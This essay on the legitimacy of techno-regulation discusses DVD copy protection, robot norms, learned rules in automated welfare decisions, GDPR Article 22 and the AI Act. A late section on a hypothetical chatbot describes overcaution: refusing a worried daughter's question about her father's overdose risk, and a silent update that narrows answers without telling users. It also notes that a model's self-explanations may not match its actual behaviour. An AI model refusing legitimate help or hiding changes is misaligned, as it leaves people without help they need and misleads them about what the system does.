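Leenes belongs largely under input legitimacy as Goldoni understands it, although Diver discusses him under output legitimacy. As a remedy, Leenes wants developers and users to talk while the rules are taking shape, and he calls an open process a necessary condition. Diver reports this demand for deliberation and notes that it overlaps with Goldoni's two principles. Diver's classification has some basis, because Leenes spends much of his analysis asking what legal status a finished techno-norm has, and the power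 in article 29a to restore private copying applies only once somebody has blocked it.

As a safeguard, Leenes relies on talks between the parties, while Diver wants certain features in the product whether or not such talks take place. Diver's approach is more realistic for companies that don't want to consult anyone, and it gives programmers more definite instructions. But it doesn't give users a say in what the rule should be. The manufacturer of the CD could explain its copy protection fully and still have decided alone how to balance the interests of rightholder and buyer.

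Leenes came closer to Diver's approach in his own projects. He worked on PRIME, a European project to develop tools that give people control over their personal data. A customer could, for example, allow a company to use an email address for six months. The condition stayed attached to the address, the company's software deleted the address on the agreed date, and the customer could check this from a computer at home. Leenes, van den Berg and Joeri de Ruiter also built Clique, a social network where users could point at an icon to see who could read a message. Leenes says these tools were meant to show people what the technology was doing and why. But their designers wanted to protect the user, whereas a company that profits from a restriction has less reason to explain it.

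Bert-Jaap Koops, another Tilburg colleague, drew up a list of criteria for such technology in 2008, which Leenes called an important step. According to Diver, the primary criteria include the rule of law and democracy, while the secondary ones include openness, accountability, audits, choice and good default settings. Koops warned that some criteria depend on culture. Diver doubts that designers in small companies could apply such a list, since they would have to interpret substantive law. Diver also counts Koops among the writers on output legitimacy, although Koops had called the process of developing technology a key focus because technology is so hard to withdraw. Diver's category evidently includes writers who care about process but do not turn that concern into requirements for designers.

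### Legitimacy and acceptance in the 2026 book

In *Regulating the new*, Leenes lists seven regulatory instruments besides code: command, competition, contract, consensus, communication, claims and compensation. Each has different strengths and side effects, and he says much of the regulator's skill lies in choosing and combining them. He also says the power of companies such as Google and Meta raises questions about the legitimacy of what they do.

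The opening chapter outlines a three-part test of whether an intervention is legal, legitimate and accepted. The final chapter takes up the same test. Legitimacy depends on whether the right body made the rule in the right way and with proper accountability. Acceptance depends on whether the people bound by the rule think it is worth obeying. Leenes warns that a lawful and well-designed intervention can still fail because people ignore it, resent it or work around it.

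Acceptance is a less reliable test for techno-regulation than for written law. If many people ignore a statute, the legislature can see that something is wrong. In a survey of 1,000 people that Leenes cited in 2010, about 75 per cent said they would go on downloading music and films even if the government banned it. But a constitutive techno-norm can make people comply even if they reject it or do not know it exists. The regulator may then learn of their objections only when somebody cracks the software.

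## Techno-regulation by AI systems

The DVD player, the speed bump and the web filter all apply rules that somebody chose in advance. Artificial intelligence complicates this in two ways. A robot itself acts in the world, so its makers must decide which rules it should follow as well as which it should impose on people. A system that learns from data may apply a rule that nobody wrote down. Leenes has written about both problems, each time with a co-author.

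### Laws on, by and in robots

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three moral laws. Engineers have mostly ignored these laws because they have been working on basic functions, such as moving about and avoiding obstacles. Leenes and Federica Lucivero (2015) point out in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* that such functions are far removed from morality. Robots that enter everyday life will have to observe social and legal norms. For example, a hospital robot should not interrupt a mourning family, and a street-cleaning robot has to obey the traffic rules.

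Leenes and Lucivero distinguish regulation on robots, by robots and in robots. Regulation on robots is law that governs robots from outside, such as the European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for automated driving systems, which Leenes mentions in his 2026 book. In regulation by robots, the machine steers people. An example would be Hildebrandt's device that detects a tired driver and acts on the motor. Regulation in robots means building a norm into the machine's behaviour, as when programmers make an automated car keep to the speed limit.

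Leenes's definition of techno-regulation covers only human behaviour, so a rule about what a robot does seems to fall outside it. But the same code can regulate both a machine and its user. An automated car that never exceeds the speed limit also stops its passenger from exceeding it. A driver in an emergency can take a speed bump fast, whereas a passenger in the automated car may have no such choice. Whether this effect on the user counts as techno-regulation depends on whether somebody intended it.

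Leenes and Lucivero argue that because robots act on their own, designers and regulators must ask how to make their behaviour comply with the law, and that regulation by design is one way to do so. They also hint that programmers could use formal models of legal reasoning from research on AI and law. Copying the traffic code into a self-driving car would not be enough, as the speed limit on Dutch residential streets shows. The written rule, "walking pace", was of no use to a programmer until the Dutch Supreme Court put a number on it. Where no court has made a rule this precise, the programmer has to decide what it means before the car leaves the factory.

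### When the rule comes from data

In *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making*, Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes (2018) treat automated decisions with legal effects as a type of techno-regulation. Public bodies traditionally designed the norms in such systems consciously, but now increasingly use data science to devise them. A programmer who picks a number knows that there is a choice to make, but people who use data science this way may not. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes argue that devising norms this way conflicts with the rule of law, the principle that public authorities must themselves act under the law. They discuss three challenges, which concern law as a normative, a causative and a moral enterprise.

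Calling these decisions techno-regulation stretches the concept. A program that calculates a benefit changes what a person receives, rather than directly changing their behaviour as a ticket gate does. It steers behaviour only if people know, or can guess, what counts in their favour. They cannot adapt to a rule that the system has learned and nobody can see.

Belgian law contains an open norm that lets migrants in the country apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. In *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2024) imagines a system that recommends how to decide these applications. If developers write its rules by hand, they have to choose beforehand which events are exceptional and which data would prove them. A system that learns from data can instead derive criteria from patterns in that data.

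In the second case, people still select the data, design the algorithm and decide what the system should optimise, but they need not decide which circumstances are exceptional. The question of who set the rule then has several partial answers, and the system's makers may be as surprised by the rule as the people subject to it.

The American state of Idaho used an algorithm to set benefit budgets for disabled adults. People whose budgets had suddenly fallen brought a class action, which revealed that several inputs indicating greater need lowered the budget. Smuha reports that recording another neurological impairment lowered one type of budget by $8,095, a high need for help with eating lowered it by $5,715, and a need for full support with laundry lowered it by $4,201. The inputs probably overlapped too much for the statistical method to separate their effects.

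Idaho meant to set budgets by machine, but presumably nobody meant to give people less money because they needed help with eating. Under Leenes's requirement of intention, the system as a whole would count as deliberate, but its most harmful rule would count as a side effect. This is awkward, because that rule decided how much money people got.

The Idaho errors could at least be stated as dollar amounts that were too high or too low. Emre Bayamlıoğlu, then a researcher at Tilburg, explains why other learned rules are harder to state. A rational decision can in theory be broken down into if-then rules. But a system that starts from many variables has to combine and reduce them, and the resulting features may no longer correspond to anything a person would recognise. Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, gives the examples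 of a health insurer that predicts overweight from spelling mistakes and a lender that scores people by the length of their screen names. Such a correlation may be accidental. Even if it holds, it does not provide the kind of cause that people expect as the basis for a decision about them. This objection seems close to the "causative" challenge in the joint article.

A learned rule can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because retraining on new data may shift the weight of every factor. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that rules should be general and reasonably constant, and Diver reviews attempts to apply his principles to software. Brownsword worries that profiling could produce as many rules as there are people. The legal scholar Lodewijk Asscher asks whether users have any guarantee that nobody will change the rules "during the game". Users may not know that their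 rules differ from their neighbours'. In an experiment that came to light in 2014, Facebook altered people's news feeds to influence their emotions. Diver uses this example to show how users can wrongly believe they are all having the same experience.

Rules that people write by hand can do as much damage as rules that a system learns from data. In 2006, Indiana launched a plan to automate the eligibility checks for several welfare programmes. Its system treated any departure from the application procedure, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, and people lost their benefits. In the Netherlands, the tax authority read the law on childcare allowance so strictly that parents who had acted in good faith but could not prove some of their costs or hours had to repay the whole year's allowance. Critics in both cases could at least say what the rule was, which is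 harder when a system has learned the rule from data.

### How to contest a learned rule

In 2008, Leenes wrote that people subject to automated decisions based on profiles need to know the relevant data and "the rules (heuristics) used to draw the inferences", so that they can check the inferences and seek a remedy for unjust ones. Bayamlıoğlu quotes this passage and builds on it, arguing that the organisation that made the decision should reconstruct it as if it had applied rules to facts, much as a court does, rather than explain how the machine works.

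Someone could then challenge the decision on two grounds. Suppose a health insurer notices that a customer has searched for deep-fryers, infers that the customer eats fried food and raises the premium. The customer can object that searching for a fryer is poor evidence of a diet, or accept the inference and ask why this level of risk should lead to this premium. Bayamlıoğlu adds that people need to know who else receives the result, what they might use it for, and which of the many parties involved, from data brokers to system designers, is responsible for which part.

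The scheme ends with four questions for the organisation. Did the training data represent people like the person concerned, and if not, how much does that matter? Can the organisation justify the consequences with legally, ethically and socially acceptable reasons? Did it use the results for the purpose it declared? Has it told people how to contest the decision and who is liable if it is not transparent enough?

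The second question is the most useful, because answering it requires a justification rather than a technical description. An insurer may be unable to explain how its model combined a thousand variables, but it can still be made to defend charging people more for bad spelling. Somebody must first discover, however, that spelling affected the price. Bayamlıoğlu concedes that such scrutiny may be impossible for deep-learning systems, since nobody designed them for it. The proposed answer, which draws on Hildebrandt, is that a decision may be unlawful in itself if those responsible cannot meet these demands, so the organisation that chose to use an unreadable system would bear the consequences.

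Because even a well-informed objection needs proof, Diver wants designers to make sure that software can produce evidence a court can understand. Hildebrandt (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law*, would start even earlier. She proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would oblige developers, lawyers and the people subject to a system's decisions to question its design as adversaries. This resembles the talks between developers and users that Leenes recommended in 2010, except that Hildebrandt expects the participants to argue.

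### What European law requires

European law already gives people some of these means. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, put forward a point of view and contest the outcome. Bayamlıoğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, reads this as a guarantee of due process with concrete consequences for transparency. The argument is sensible, since a right to contest a decision is hard to use without knowing what the decision was based on. Scholars still dispute whether the regulation also contains a full right to an explanation,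 a requirement that Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls fundamental "yet controversial".

The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, adds requirements for the systems themselves. It provides for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and it requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* describes the relevant provisions of both laws as safeguards for fair results and fair procedures, which include due process, consistency and the right to an explanation.

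The human in these arrangements may be a weak safeguard. According to Smuha, officials tend to follow a system's suggestion even when they are free to reject it, because they have targets for how fast they handle files, often lack the information to dispute the result, and work with mathematics that seems objective. An official who rejects the suggestion may also have to write a justification, whereas agreeing takes no effort. Article 22 is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it covers decisions made *solely* by automated means. Organisations can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process, and a court would then have to determine whether that person really decided anything.

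### A chatbot that refuses a request

Leenes gave his lecture twelve years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so applying his questions to chatbots extends his account to a case the lecture does not discuss. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much of her father's heart medicine would be dangerous, because he may have taken his tablets twice. The chatbot declines to answer. Or suppose it used to give her a figure but, since its last update, only advises her to see a doctor, without mentioning the change.

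Several parties may have set the rule behind the refusal. The developer trains the model and gives it instructions, and a pharmacy that uses the model on its website may add its own. The rule may also come from the law, if the developer is trying to avoid liability. The woman cannot tell where the rule came from, so in Leenes's terms she does not know whether she has encountered an instrumental techno-norm, which carries out a rule set elsewhere, or an intrinsic one.

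Intention is also hard to establish. The developer may have trained the model not to help people poison themselves or others, and the model may have extended this refusal to a worried daughter. By Leenes's definition, refusing the poisoner is then techno-regulation and refusing the daughter is a side effect of it, even though both receive the same message. If the developer learns that the model refuses people like the daughter and leaves it unchanged, the developer is in a similar position to the building owner who knowingly keeps the steps.

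The two versions of the story differ most in how visible the rule is to the woman. An open refusal is like the police filter's stop page. The vaguer answer after the update is closer to the false error message, because she may think it is the best the chatbot can do and never suspect a rule. She could ask the chatbot for its reasons, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may not match what produced the answer.

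Her options for challenging the refusal are mostly informal. She can explain why she is asking, reword the question or try a competitor. These methods sometimes work, so the norm is less rigid than a region code and falls between the regulative and the constitutive. Legal remedies are less promising. A refusal to answer will rarely have the legal or similarly significant effect that Article 22 requires, and a notice that she is talking to a machine does not disclose which rules it applies. The legal position would be different if the chatbot decided whether her insurer would pay for the medicine.

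### Published rules without a vote

Unlike the makers of DVD players, some AI companies publish the rules they want their models to follow. *Three types of normativity*, from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, points out that written text puts norms in plain view, whereas norms in a technical design can affect people invisibly. Publishing the rules lets users, journalists and regulators compare them with what the chatbot does and complain if it departs from them.

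But the model may not follow the published text. A document about a language model describes what the company hopes its training will produce, whereas the region code in a DVD player is the techno-norm itself, and anyone who can read the software can read the norm. The woman with the question about tablets might find that the document allows an answer and still not get one. Openness about techno-norms would therefore also require the company to report how the model behaves in practice and to announce changes that users would notice.

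Publishing the rules also falls short of the deliberation that Leenes asked for in 2011. A company that writes its rules alone and posts them online makes them knowable, as Goldoni demands, but gives its users no say. Inviting comments on a draft would come closer to deliberation if the company explained which comments it followed and why it rejected the rest. The company would still make the final decision, however, and the users who comment are unlikely to resemble the millions who do not.

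### Can a machine apply "reasonable"?

In 2010 Leenes doubted that code could leave room for judgement, because a constitutive techno-norm either allows an action or prevents it. Language models weaken this doubt considerably. A developer can instruct one to refuse "unreasonable" requests without defining the word, and the model will apply the instruction to situations nobody listed. It can also grant part of a request, for instance by telling the woman which symptoms call for an ambulance while withholding the lethal dose.

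Smuha objects that people cannot challenge an algorithmic system by explaining that their situation does not fit its rules, since the system lacks human understanding. This is true of the Indiana software but no longer of every system, because a person can type the explanation into a chatbot and may get a different answer. The change could matter in cases like one she describes from the Court of Justice of the EU. An applicant for protection had to show a "serious and individual threat" from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict. The authority divided the number of casualties in the area by its population and rejected the application on that figure alone. The court warned against relying on such a number in this way. No algorithm was involved, but older software would have needed a figure like this, whereas a language model could process the applicant's whole file.

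Applying open norms makes an AI system less predictable. Two people with the same problem may get different answers because they worded it differently, and the same person may get a different answer tomorrow. A persuasive liar may also do better than an honest applicant who writes badly. Open norms in legislation reduce legal certainty too, but courts gradually restore some of it by publishing their decisions. Once the Dutch Supreme Court had ruled on walking pace, drivers and police officers could rely on its figure. A chatbot's ruling on what is reasonable normally stays in one private conversation, so it doesn't guide anyone else and no higher court reviews it. Developers could make the model more consistent by publishing collections of difficult cases and testing each new version against them. But the more closely they tied it to those cases, the less room it would have to consider unforeseen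 circumstances, which are the reason for having an open norm.
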